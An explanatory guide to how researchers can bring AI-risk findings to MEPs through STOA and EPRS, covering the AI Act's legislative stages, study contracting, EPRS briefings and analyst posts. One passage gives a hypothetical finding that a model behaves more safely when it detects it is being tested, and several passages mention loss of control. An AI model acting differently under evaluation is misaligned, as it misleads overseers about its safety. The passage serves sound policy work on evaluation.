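# Informing Members of the European Parliament on AI risk through STOA and the European Parliamentary Research Service

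## What STOA and EPRS are and where they enter EU lawmaking

The European Parliament is the European Union's directly elected chamber. Its members (MEPs) adopt most EU laws jointly with the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. Several in-house bodies provide the Parliament with analysis on technology. One of them, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), is a group of MEPs that commissions studies and holds events. Another, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), is the Parliament's research department. Its officials write briefings and run STOA's secretariat.

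STOA and EPRS both work on artificial intelligence, including AI risk, the harm that AI systems may do, from unfair decisions about a job or a loan to accidents and misuse on a large scale. A researcher with findings on these risks can reach legislators by carrying out a study for STOA, contributing to an EPRS briefing or foresight note, or taking a post as an analyst. Neither STOA nor EPRS can amend a law. MEPs can, but only at certain stages, so the effect of a finding depends a good deal on when it arrives.

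### How a law passes through the Parliament

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text, and the Parliament and the Council then amend it until they agree on the wording. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, followed this procedure. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

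The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, from "unacceptable" through "high" to "limited". It had no chapter on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots). According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added that chapter later, among other changes. So the part of the law that matters most to people who study the most capable models was added after the proposal, during the stage that STOA and EPRS exist to inform.

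In the Parliament, a proposal goes to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and leads negotiations on it. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the file. Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The *Historic Timeline* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, shows that this arrangement was in place only on 1 December 2021, more than seven months after the proposal. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, became rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE. They published their draft report, a set of proposed changes to the Commission's text, on 20 April 2022.

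That first year was probably the best time to influence the Act from outside. Two MEPs and their staff could put an idea into the draft report without winning a vote, and everyone else then had to react to it. There was also time for long documents, since the *Guide to the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* gives no time limit for the first reading, when the Parliament first settles its position. One of the Parliament's policy departments commissioned a study on the ethics and law of biometric techniques, which came out on 6 August 2021, eight months before the draft report.

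The next window, for MEPs to table their own amendments, was much shorter. It closed on 1 June 2022, six weeks after the draft report, and MEPs tabled thousands. Other committees could also propose changes in formal opinions. The Industry, Research and Energy committee had published a draft opinion in March 2022, and the Legal Affairs committee adopted the last of the opinions on 5 September. An MEP with no seat on a lead committee could therefore still be worth talking to. Six weeks is little time to read a hundred-page study and turn it into legal wording, so a short briefing fits this stage better.

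Once the amendments are in, the rapporteur tries to merge them. The rapporteur often proposes compromise amendments that take the different views into account, according to a guide to parliamentary terms by L24, a Lithuanian news site. For the AI Act this phase lasted almost a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through, in the autumn of 2022. The deadline for ordinary amendments had passed months before, so anything the committees wanted to add in response had to go into the compromises or wait for the plenary, the sitting of all MEPs.

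IMCO and LIBE adopted their report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The plenary voted on 14 June, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. Amendments are still possible in plenary, but only the committee responsible, a political group or enough MEPs acting together (40, according to *Terminology for Parliamentary Work*, a 2024 glossary from TermCoord, the Parliament's terminology unit) may table them.

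Negotiations with the Council, which had settled its own position on 6 December 2022, began that same evening, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported. The two sides meet in trilogues, closed-door talks that the Commission also joins. Parliament's team includes at least the shadow rapporteurs of every group that wishes to join, though earlier teams did not always include them, according to an EPRS (2025) briefing on trilogues. Even so, the audience for outside analysis shrinks at this point from 700-odd MEPs to a handful and their assistants, who need answers about particular clauses. A new report has very little chance of reaching them unless it comes from someone they already know and trust.

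The AI Act trilogues ran from June 2023 until Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. After that the wording was in practice fixed, since any substantive change would have reopened the deal. The member states' ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. IMCO and LIBE approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and the plenary approved it on 13 March. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) lists these steps. The Council adopted the law on 21 May, the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

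Most EU laws are agreed at first reading, so a researcher who misses that stage has usually missed the chance to inform the law. EPRS puts the share agreed at first reading at 89% for the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term and 86% for the next one. If the first reading fails, each institution has three months, extendable by one, for a second reading. If that also fails, a conciliation committee has six weeks, extendable by two, to find a joint text.

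The AI Act now applies in part, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moved those rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and the institutions signed it less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026. The next file may therefore not have the unhurried first year of drafting that the original Act had.

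### The STOA panel

STOA dates back to October 1985, when the Parliament adopted a report by Rolf Linkohr, a German MEP, calling for its own technology assessment office. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options for dealing with them. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from EPTA, the European network of such offices, records the reasoning that committees and political groups had needs that "can be met only by an autonomous technology assessment office". The role for external researchers also goes back to Linkohr's report, which proposed that the office award contracts to outside experts.

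The Parliament's Bureau, its governing body for administrative matters, approved the plan for STOA in June 1986. STOA began work in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot and became permanent in September 1988. The initials come from its original name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The Bureau gave it rules in January 2003 and amended them four times, most recently in May 2015, according to STOA's *History and mission*. Article 1 tasks the panel with supplying committees with impartial studies on new technologies, organising debates between politicians, scientists and the public, and helping national parliaments build up similar offices.

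In January 2026 the panel had 27 members, nominated by eleven committees: agriculture, culture, employment, environment, internal market, international trade, industry and research, legal affairs, civil liberties, regional development and transport. These include the two committees that led on the AI Act, but not foreign affairs or defence, which one would expect to cover military uses of AI. The panel had 25 members in 2019, and its size may have changed again since January 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, a directory entry last modified in June 2026, gives 28 members from twelve committees.

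All MEPs may attend the panel's meetings, which are public and streamed online, but only its members vote. They decide everything STOA does, including which studies it pays for. In February 2020 the panel put "artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies" first among its thematic priorities, and in November 2022 it narrowed its focus to three fields, one of which is digitalisation and AI.

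Four MEPs form the STOA Bureau, which leads the panel and is separate from the Bureau of the Parliament. On 24 October 2024 the panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, as chair. Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a Spanish social democrat, became first vice-chair, and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, became second vice-chair. The fourth seat belongs to the Parliament's vice-president responsible for STOA, currently Victor Negrescu, a Romanian social democrat.

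The current leaders of the STOA panel are near the end of their term. The European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) says the term lasts two and a half years, which would end in April 2027 if counted from the vote. Filote and Furman (2024), in *Linking tech, science & policy*, describe it as the first half of the parliamentary term, which ends in January 2027. Panel members also serve for two and a half years. The committees then appoint new members or reappoint current ones, and the panel holds a constituent meeting to elect a chair and two vice-chairs.

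Forming a new panel can be slow. When the 2014 panel met to elect its leaders, only five committees had appointed anyone, and the environment committee was asking for four seats instead of two, according to STOA's minutes (2014). In 2019 the panel chose its leaders on 24 October and planned to discuss its priorities on 28 November, according to Kuljanic and Millar, writing for EPRS. Both delays followed European elections, and a mid-term change may go faster. Some members also stay on. In 2019 Ehler was already first vice-chair, and Ijabs held the post he holds now. Still, a researcher who has won over one member of the panel in late 2026 should check the following spring whether that MEP still sits on it.

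### EPRS, the secretariat and the policy departments

The Parliament created EPRS on 1 November 2013 by merging several analytical and support services. It has four directorates, according to EPRS's *About*. The Members' Research Service writes public briefings on EU policies and laws and answers individual MEPs' questions in confidence. The Directorate for Impact Assessment and Foresight checks the Commission's impact assessments, evaluates how existing laws work, and houses the Scientific Foresight Unit, which serves as STOA's secretariat. The other two run the library and manage EPRS's own resources. The European Parliament's *DG for Parliamentary Research Services* listed the same four directorates in June 2026, with Anders Rasmussen as director-general.

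The STOA panel is made up of elected politicians, who choose the topics and carry the political responsibility. Its secretariat, the Scientific Foresight Unit, is staffed by officials who manage the studies, write foresight notes, and stay when the politicians change. Outsiders tend to confuse the two, partly because the Parliament writes the unit's name as "Scientific Foresight Unit (STOA)". Emails to STOA's general address go to the officials.

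The policy departments are separate from both STOA and EPRS. They belong to other parts of the Parliament's administration, and each serves a fixed group of committees. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* assigns IMCO to a unit for economy and growth and LIBE to a unit for justice, civil liberties and institutional affairs, so a law like the AI Act, with both as lead committees, now falls to two units. The policy departments also commission studies from outside experts, including studies on AI. One of these was the biometrics study of August 2021, in which STOA had no part. Readers can easily confuse the policy departments' work with that of EPRS, because the Parliament publishes both on one website, European Parliament Research. In November 2026 its front page had an EPRS summary of the latest plenary session next to policy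 department pages on climate talks and on gender bias in AI.

| Body | Who works in it | Who may ask it for work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOA panel | MEPs | Any MEP or body of the Parliament may propose a project; the panel decides | Studies by outside experts, workshops, lectures |
| Scientific Foresight Unit | EPRS officials | The panel; committees may also ask EPRS to assess technological options | Management of STOA studies, foresight notes |
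| Members' Research Service | EPRS officials | Any MEP | Public briefings, confidential answers |
| Policy departments | Officials outside EPRS | Committees, delegations and the Parliament's leadership | Studies, briefings and workshops for committees |

The third column includes no outside researchers because only someone inside the Parliament can make a formal request, though anyone with a finding on AI risk can suggest a topic to any of these bodies. The policy departments feed most directly into a law in progress, because the leading MEPs of each group on a committee decide which external studies to order, and the authors generally present the results at a committee meeting. STOA is less involved in the daily business of any one committee, so it is freer to study a technology before the Commission has proposed a law on it.

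Nothing these bodies produce is binding. A committee may ignore a study it ordered, and a STOA panel member may vote against the recommendations of a study the panel paid for. A finding enters a law only if an MEP writes it up as an amendment and finds a majority for it.

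## How a study is proposed, contracted and published

A STOA study begins with a proposal from a committee or an individual MEP, so a researcher with evidence on a risk such as the use of AI models in cyberattacks first has to find an MEP who wants the Parliament to look into it. An MEP who sits on the STOA panel is a more useful sponsor, because panel members vote on proposals.

### From proposal to decision

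The panel usually decides on the basis of a recommendation from the STOA Bureau, the four MEPs who lead it, according to EPTA. Article 6 of the STOA Rules sets four criteria, which the European Parliament's *Projects* page lists:

- how relevant the subject is to the Parliament's work
- how interesting the proposal is scientifically and technologically
- how important it is strategically, and how well it fits the panel's priorities
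- what scientific evidence on the subject is available

A proposal on AI has an advantage on the third criterion because digitalisation and AI is one of the panel's three priority fields. The first criterion is easiest to meet when the Commission has announced a law or a committee is already working on one. The fourth is ambiguous because existing evidence could count in favour of a proposal, by giving a contractor research to draw on, or against it, since someone may already have done the work. A careful sponsor would cite the existing research and name the question that no earlier study for the Parliament has answered. STOA posts a list of its ongoing work on the European Parliament's *News* page, most recently in November 2025, so a researcher can check whether a topic is already being studied.

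The panel may accept a proposal, modify it, merge it with others or reject it. Merging seems a real possibility for AI, because several MEPs may want studies on related subjects. A proposal on losing control of AI agents could become one chapter of a study on cybersecurity. Proposals on AI also compete with proposals on very different subjects. STOA's work in 2024 included textiles, alternative proteins, mental privacy and fishing technologies, according to ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025).

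An approved project is either a technology assessment or a scientific foresight project. Technology assessments deal with advances that scientists understand fairly well, and end in a set of policy options. Foresight projects deal with uncertain developments, including unlikely ones, that could affect society over 20 to 50 years. Research on the failures of current AI models fits technology assessment. Research on catastrophic risks from more capable systems looks closer to foresight, but that time frame is too long if the researcher expects the danger within a few years.

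The secretariat then writes the specifications, which set out the questions the contractor must answer, and the panel makes the final decision on them. A researcher can still influence the questions at this point through the sponsoring MEP, but helping too much could rule them out of the contract. The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs these contracts, requires the Parliament to reject a bidder who helped prepare the tender documents if this distorts competition and the distortion cannot be remedied any other way.

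### The STOA framework contract

Every few years, the Parliament signs a framework contract with a few suppliers. It normally orders individual STOA studies from them rather than running an open competition for each one. The contract has several lots, each covering one subject area with its own suppliers and budget.

The best public figures come from the July 2018 contract. TenderInfo's *Multiple framework service contract in 5 lots* reproduces the award notice from TED, the EU's online journal of public tenders.

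| Lot | Subject | Bids | Contractors chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transport and energy | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Natural resources | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | Information society | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | Health and life sciences | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Science policy and communication | 3 | 3 |

Each lot was worth EUR 598,000, and the whole contract EUR 2.99 million. That total only adds up if the contractors in each lot shared its budget. The notice lists the full EUR 598,000 beside each contractor's name, which makes the contract look several times larger than it was. An even split, which was not guaranteed, would have given each of the five contractors in Lot 3, the digital lot, about EUR 120,000 over the life of the contract. That might pay for one or two substantial studies.

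The contractors in the digital lot were the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), the Joint Institute for Innovation Policy, VDI Technologiezentrum, Iclaves and IDATE. KIT won a place in all five lots, and the Joint Institute and VDI in four each. The description of the digital lot covers subjects such as cloud computing, data privacy, radio spectrum and digital rights, along with the misuse of technology and the security risks that arise when it fails. It does not mention AI, so a study of AI risk would have had to fall under misuse or security risks.

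Bids needed at least 65 points out of 100 for quality before the Parliament looked at their price. Quality then counted for 67% of the final score and price for 33%. The notice does not include the formula, but EU tenders often give full marks for price to the cheapest bid and fewer to the others in proportion:

Score = 67 × (quality ÷ 100) + 33 × (lowest price ÷ price of this bid)

The two bids below are invented, to illustrate how the weighting works. The prices stand for the cost of a typical study.

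| Invented bid | Quality | Price | Points for quality | Points for price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established consortium | 85 | EUR 100,000 | 56.95 | 26.40 | 83.35 |
| Small institute | 72 | EUR 80,000 | 48.24 | 33.00 | 81.24 |

The small institute is a fifth cheaper but still comes second. To overtake the consortium, it would have to bid below about EUR 73,600 or write a better proposal. If it scored 64 points for quality, it would be excluded whatever its price. A framework contract can go to several bidders, so second place may still be enough. In 2018, five of the six bids for the digital lot won a place.

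### The 2023 renewal

STOA's current contract with the European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG) dates from 13 April 2023, according to ITA (2023), the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences and a member of ETAG. The group is a consortium led by KIT, with members in Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Norway and Portugal. It has worked for STOA since 2005, according to KIT's *Scientific Political Consulting for the European Parliament* (2023), and the current contract runs for five years. An earlier contract began in March 2014 (*New Framework Contract for Providing Scientific Services on TA*). ETAG's work for the Parliament includes a study of deepfakes, which are videos and other media that AI has generated or altered to deceive.

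Neither KIT nor ITA gives the current contract's value or lots, or names any other winners. DevelopmentAid's *Multiple Framework Service Contract for the Provision of External Expertise*, a tender database entry, adds only a reference number, EPRS/STOA/SER/22/013. The 2018 figures are therefore a guide to the size of these contracts, but the current figures may differ.

### The separate contract for impact assessment

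EPRS also has a framework contract for assessing the impact of proposed laws and evaluating existing ones. It is separate from STOA's, with its own suppliers, budget and lots. The Parliament and the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, put it out to tender in October 2023. The European Parliament's *External Expertise for Ex-ante Impact Assessment, Ex-post Evaluation, Estimating European Added Value* (2023) describes nine lots worth EUR 5.7 million in total over up to four years. Quality counts for 70% and price for 30%, which favours a low-priced bid slightly less than STOA's weighting does. In the invented example, the small institute would lose by 3.1 points instead of 2.1.

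None of the nine lots is for AI or digital policy. The two committees that led on the AI Act, IMCO and LIBE, have their subjects in different lots. IMCO's are in Lot 2 (EUR 810,000), along with industry, research, transport and tourism. LIBE's are in Lot 5 (EUR 750,000), which covers constitutional and legal affairs, civil liberties, justice and home affairs.

In June 2026 the Parliament announced a maximum value of EUR 1.125 million for Lot 5, 50% more than the original estimate. The European Parliament's *EPRS/DIRB/SER/25/022N Negotiated procedure without publication of a contract notice* (2026) attributes the increase to higher prices and greater demand for studies than expected. Lot 5 could cover an evaluation of police use of facial recognition, but also one on asylum or electoral law. The notice does not break down the demand by subject, so it does not show whether demand for studies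 on AI grew.

The four suppliers in the notice are the Centre for European Policy Studies (a Brussels think tank), Milieu Consulting, Tetra Tech International Development and Asterisk Research and Analysis. They compete again for each order until the contract ends on 10 September 2028. The Parliament negotiated the EUR 375,000 increase without a new call for bids, so no other supplier could compete for it.

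### From finished draft to publication

A recent study on AI and public participation in EU policymaking illustrates the last stages. DLR Projektträger (2026), a German organisation that manages research programmes, coordinated the work with two partners, the research institute IQIB and the Danish foundation Democracy X. The team analysed 94 digital participation tools, finished the study in January 2026 and presented it to the STOA panel on 12 March. The European Parliament (2026) published it in May, with policy options on governance, procedure and technical design. *Civic AI* (2026), from the European Science-Media Hub, describes a workshop that STOA held on the same subject on 9 June.

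About four months passed between completion and publication, on top of the time taken by the panel's decision and the research. If a file moved as fast as the Digital Omnibus on AI, an MEP who proposed a STOA study the day the Commission published its text would probably receive the study after the vote.

Results can reach MEPs before publication. According to EPTA in 2017, STOA approaches the relevant committees and arranges presentations by the experts when a project ends, when important interim results come in, or when events make the subject topical. For AI, early presentations may matter more than the published report, since a serious incident halfway through a project could get the experts a hearing in the committee drafting the law.

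STOA's 2004 rules allowed the panel to commission outside scientists to evaluate a request for a study before the call for tenders, and to judge the quality of the finished study, according to Times Higher Education's *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit*. The Parliament has amended the rules three times since, so a researcher who hopes to act as a reviewer should ask the secretariat about current practice.

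### Ways in for an outside researcher

The most direct way into a study is to write part of it for a contract holder. STOA says its contractors include individual researchers, but every contractor on the 2018 list was an institute or a consultancy. A lone specialist, or a small institute that tests AI models, has a better chance as a partner. The 2004 rules required contractors to build teams of scientific institutions from several member states, which gave consortium leaders a reason to look abroad for expertise they lacked. The person to approach at KIT in 2023 was Miltos Ladikas. *Policy advice to the European Parliament* (2023), an announcement by ITAS, the KIT institute that leads ETAG, identifies him as the coordinator of KIT's work for STOA. The impact assessment contract looks less open to partners, since the June 2026 notice records no subcontracting for any of the four suppliers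 in Lot 5.

A researcher can also speak at a STOA workshop without a contract. On 29 April 2025 STOA held one on AI in science. Lina Gálvez Muñoz, the panel's first vice-chair, opened it, and Serge Belongie, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Copenhagen, gave the introductory speech, according to the programme from the European Parliament (2025). The European Science-Media Hub, which STOA runs, had published interviews with the keynote speakers beforehand. The European Parliament (2025) reported on its research blog that the workshop ended with an announcement that STOA would launch a study on open science and the effects of generative AI on scientific exchange. The panel may have planned that study anyway, but the speakers presented their views to MEPs before it began, when there was still time to influence its questions.

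STOA also has a smaller format, "STOA meets experts". The minutes in the European Parliament's *STOA Panel Meeting* (2024) list one such session, a 90-minute one on nuclear fuel. A session this short would suit a researcher with one clear finding on AI better than a year-long project would.

These routes all have limits. An author who joins a study after the order has gone out must answer the questions in the specifications, even if the research points to a more important one. The Financial Regulation also requires bidders to be free of conflicting interests that could harm their work on the contract. An institute that takes money from an AI company, or campaigns for particular amendments to the law under study, should expect questions about this.

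Established consortia also have an advantage. ETAG will have supplied STOA for more than twenty years by the time its present contract ends. It won that contract less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, so an institute founded since then to study general-purpose AI has had no chance to bid against it. Incumbents seem to have faced few rivals in 2018, however, when the Parliament received 21 bids across the five lots and accepted 18. Putting together a bid was probably harder than winning with one. A contractor in the digital lot had to cover everything from radio spectrum to e-government, and very few organisations that work on AI risk could do that.

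The system also has merits. MEPs choose the question but cannot simply hand the study to an institute that shares their views, because the suppliers have already won their places in an open competition on published criteria. The Parliament pays for the work, so an AI company cannot buy a study by offering to fund it. Framework contracts also save time. The impact assessment contract took almost a year from tender notice to entry into force, judging by its end date and four-year limit. If every study needed its own open tender, even half that delay would make most of them useless for a law in progress.

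The quality of the studies is harder to judge. In a survey STOA carried out in early 2014, the MEPs on its panel and a sample of Parliament staff considered it a credible source, but thought the quality of its information and the format of its products could be improved. The quality threshold applies to a bidder's proposal, before the study is written. For a technical subject such as the evaluation of AI models, the study's quality depends a lot on whether the winning consortium brings in people who do that work.

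The next opportunity to join the list of suppliers will probably be a call for bids in 2027. The current STOA contract ends in April 2028 if it runs its full five years, and the reference numbers of the last two contracts date from the year before signature. A small institute that wants to join a consortium should approach the consortium leaders before the call appears, while they are still choosing partners.

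## Briefings on general-purpose AI and the analysts who write them

A STOA study can easily take longer to complete than the law it is supposed to inform. EPRS analysts work faster because they mostly condense what others have already published. A researcher's work can therefore reach MEPs without a contract, and sometimes without the researcher knowing. EPRS issues nearly 1,000 publications a year, and a finding on AI risk may appear in one of them as a single sentence that the analyst chooses.

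### The formats

The lengths and triggers below come from recent examples, not from a rulebook.

| Format | Length | Author | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At a Glance" note | About 1,000 words | Analyst in the Members' Research Service | A new technology, document or deadline |
| Briefing | 3,000 words or more | Analyst in the Members' Research Service | A policy debate that has built up over time |
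| Tracker of a law in progress | Varies | Analyst who follows the file | A new stage in the procedure |
| "What if" note | About 1,000 words | Scientific Foresight Unit | A development that may happen |
| STOA workshop | About three hours | Outside speakers | A topic of interest to the panel |

A briefing has room for conflicting evidence. *The debate on AI and jobs* (Pape, 2026) reports a 16% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022, then cites research showing that entry-level hiring was already dropping before generative AI arrived. A two-page note might have left out one of these findings, so a briefing better suits a researcher whose result is still in dispute.

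The trackers cover every proposal for substantial EU legislation, partly through an online tool called the Legislative Train Schedule. An MEP who joins a file late can use the trackers to catch up, so a researcher who spots a mistake in one should report it.

Outside experts can speak in person at workshops, but only briefly. The April 2025 workshop on generative AI in science had ten outside speakers in three hours, in English without interpretation, according to STOA's *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025). STOA announced a study at the end of the workshop. In a later programme, EPRS's *Future European research* lists the study's author as Julia Prieß-Buchheit of Kiel University, who had not spoken at the workshop.

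EPRS writes for MEPs and their staff, but the public can also read everything it publishes, according to its slides *AI and Parliaments*. EPRS has an editorial unit, but its short notes list no outside reviewers, and a standard disclaimer makes the authors solely responsible for the content. The author is therefore the right person to approach about an error or omission.

### March 2023: what general-purpose AI is

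*General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023) introduced MEPs to the models behind ChatGPT. The note came out on 31 March 2023, while the rapporteurs were still negotiating compromises on the AI Act and six weeks before the lead committees voted on it.

Madiega highlighted the models' size, their opacity and their potential to develop abilities that their makers did not intend. Most of the harms in the note were already observable, such as discrimination, toxic language, false information and risks to personal data. The note also covered copyright, liability and jobs. Madiega gave one sentence to the most alarming view, that of AI experts who wanted a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He did not explain what those experts feared.

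Madiega described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines that think abstractly and adapt to new situations, and then presented general-purpose AI as a "new wave of AGI technologies". This could have led an MEP who took it literally to conclude that AGI had arrived. A general-purpose model has many uses, while AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

The section on the AI Act is the most useful part for anyone studying how research gets into a note. It begins with a warning from scientists that the proposal had a loophole, because it classified AI systems by their intended purpose and a general-purpose model has no single one. Madiega then summarised four proposals from outside researchers:

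- Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted a separate risk category for general-purpose AI, with monitoring of systemic risks similar to that in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the Act to concentrate on specific high-risk applications, and the content moderation rules of the Digital Services Act to cover general-purpose AI.
- Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted rules that would last, with allowance for complex supply chains, open-source release and different business models.
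- Engler and Renda wanted voluntary commitments, such as a code of conduct, and clearer responsibilities along the supply chain. They would also have discouraged developers from offering their models for high-risk uses through an API, a connection that lets other companies build on a model.

Madiega endorsed none of these. The final Act has a systemic risk category and a code of practice, but MEPs did not necessarily get either idea from this note.

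### August 2025: the code of practice

By August 2025 the AI Act was law, and the question for MEPs was how companies would comply with it. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explained the voluntary code that was meant to settle this for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, with nearly 1,400 participants in the first round, and missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The final version has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

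The note covers copyright in by far the most detail. In discussing one of the five copyright measures, Marcelin and Apraxine describe robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated crawlers to leave alone, and explain why rights-holders find it inadequate for keeping their work out of training data. Systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, gets one sentence on the extra duties of providers, which include evaluating their models, reducing the risks and ensuring cybersecurity. The note does not explain how a company should test a model for dangerous abilities.

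The note links to about 35 pages. Roughly a third belong to the Commission, eight are news or opinion articles, and others come from industry associations, civil society groups and EPRS itself. Only one is an academic journal article. The analysts needed alternatives to robots.txt at that point, and the article's author had listed six.

The note contains few policy options because the Parliament had few. The Commission could give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act (a measure that applies an existing law), which a committee of national experts could block. MEPs could follow events through a joint working group of the two committees that had led on the Act. Marcelin and Apraxine did say it was important that all major providers sign the code, after Meta had refused.

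### November 2025: whether generative AI had reached its limits

Analysts can express more opinion in the "What if" notes. In *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, Kemp (2025) argued that more data, more computing power or smarter training might not remove the weaknesses of current models. The argument starts from how these models learn statistical relationships between tokens, the small units into which they break text, images or sound. This makes them very good at finding subtle patterns, but they can also mistake noise for a pattern and make serious errors on material unlike their training data. It is also impossible to see from a model's billions of parameters how it reached its answer, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve the result.

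Kemp's remedy is hybrid AI, which combines pattern recognition with explicit models of reasoning or of the real world. Examples include IBM's neuro-symbolic concept learner, which adds logical rules, and "cognitive architectures" such as Soar, which imitate the structure of human thought. Kemp also recommends AI for single domains, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some of the examples fit the argument poorly. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a neural network that learns from data without being given the rules of the game in advance.

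Kemp criticises the Commission for concentrating on the use of generative AI, as in its €700 million GenAI4EU programme, and proposes more funding for the alternatives from existing programmes and the next long-term EU budget. Kemp does not consider what MEPs should do if generative AI is not near its limits.

During 2026 it became clear that generative AI was not near its limits. Models kept improving quickly, and mathematics, which Kemp had listed as a weakness, became one of their strengths. In May 2026, six months after Kemp's note, the Parliament called for investment in European alternatives to the most advanced AI models, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

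Kemp's points about reliability are less dated. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of a report on general-purpose AI, describes leading systems that do well at some difficult tasks but fail at easier ones, although it also expects further improvement. MEPs have seen such failures in their own work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* that committee chairs complained in July 2026 about amendments drafted with AI, some of which referred to laws that do not exist.

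The note's explanation of how models fail is still worth reading, but its guess about the trend was outdated in less than a year. The case for funding several kinds of AI research does not depend on that guess and would have been stronger without it. A foresight note on a subject that moves this fast would be more useful if it set out what MEPs should do under each outcome and which signs to watch for.

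### What an analyst can use

All four teams in Madiega's list had worked out what their research meant for the text of the AI Act, and Madiega could state each proposal in a sentence or two. The journal article in the August 2025 note answered a narrow practical question. Neither analyst had space for a finding that still needed interpretation.

A laboratory might find that a model behaves more safely when it can tell that it is being tested. An analyst could use this finding more easily if the researchers added that Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and that such evaluations may therefore make a model look safer than it is. The researchers should also give the size of the effect, the models they tested and the best objection to their interpretation, since the analyst has to be fair to both sides and will look for the objection anyway.

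A one-page summary on a public website will probably help more than the paper alone, because many of the links in the August 2025 note lead to ordinary web pages. The summary should be ready before the Parliament reaches the stage it concerns. The researcher can then send it to the analyst who covers the subject, whose name is on earlier notes. One analyst who covers AI is Tristan Marcelin, who wrote the August 2025 note with Vladimir Apraxine. He also wrote the AI chapter of EPRS's outlook for 2026.

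EPRS also compiles lists of outside research in a series called "What think tanks are thinking". One list, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), linked to recent reports and commentaries on AI from major think tanks and research institutes. It appeared on 16 June 2023, two days after the plenary vote on the AI Act but in time for the negotiations with the Council. A small AI safety group might have a better chance of inclusion if it published jointly with an established think tank.

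### How much EPRS and STOA publish on advanced AI risk

Eight web searches for EPRS and STOA publications of 2025 and 2026 on AI agents, AGI, loss of control and systemic risk found no title devoted to any of these subjects. The searches may have missed publications, and they could not find the confidential answers EPRS gives to individual MEPs. They did not cover rights, liability or copyright, so there is no count of titles on those subjects for comparison. The evidence that copyright gets more attention comes from the text of the notes, mainly the one on the code of practice.

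Other publications show the same pattern. The only chapter on AI in *Ten issues to watch in 2026* (Sheil, 2026) is about how AI is changing the web. Pape expects AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, to affect jobs much more than today's tools do, but mentions them only in passing. STOA's recent publications include a note on putting AI data centres in space and a report on digital tools for simplifying regulation.

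The Commission's research centre has already gone further, with a study by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) on how to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. They discuss dangers including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and recommend reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a set capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

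An EPRS analyst could turn that study into a two-page note fairly easily. It comes from another EU institution, the kind of source that Marcelin and Apraxine used most, and MEPs have shown interest in advanced models. A researcher who wants the Parliament to pay attention to loss of control might do well to send an analyst both this study and their own.

### Working as an analyst

Researchers who would rather write briefings than hope to be cited in them can apply to become analysts. Analysts follow a policy area, write the public notes and briefings, and answer MEPs' questions. They also have some say over which subjects the Parliament hears about, since EPRS asks its policy analysts to identify the issues for the annual outlook. One analyst who understood AI agents well could make a noticeable difference there.

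There are several ways in.

| Route | Who can apply | Pay | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU recruitment competition | EU citizens with a degree and at least two EU languages | EU salary scale for officials | Permanent |
| Temporary or contract post | Mostly the same group; the vacancy notice sets the experience required | EU salary scales, with a separate one for contract staff | Usually a fixed term |
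| Secondment | Staff of national administrations | Salary from the home employer, plus an allowance from the Parliament | A limited period |
| Schuman traineeship | University graduates, mainly EU citizens | A monthly grant | Five months |

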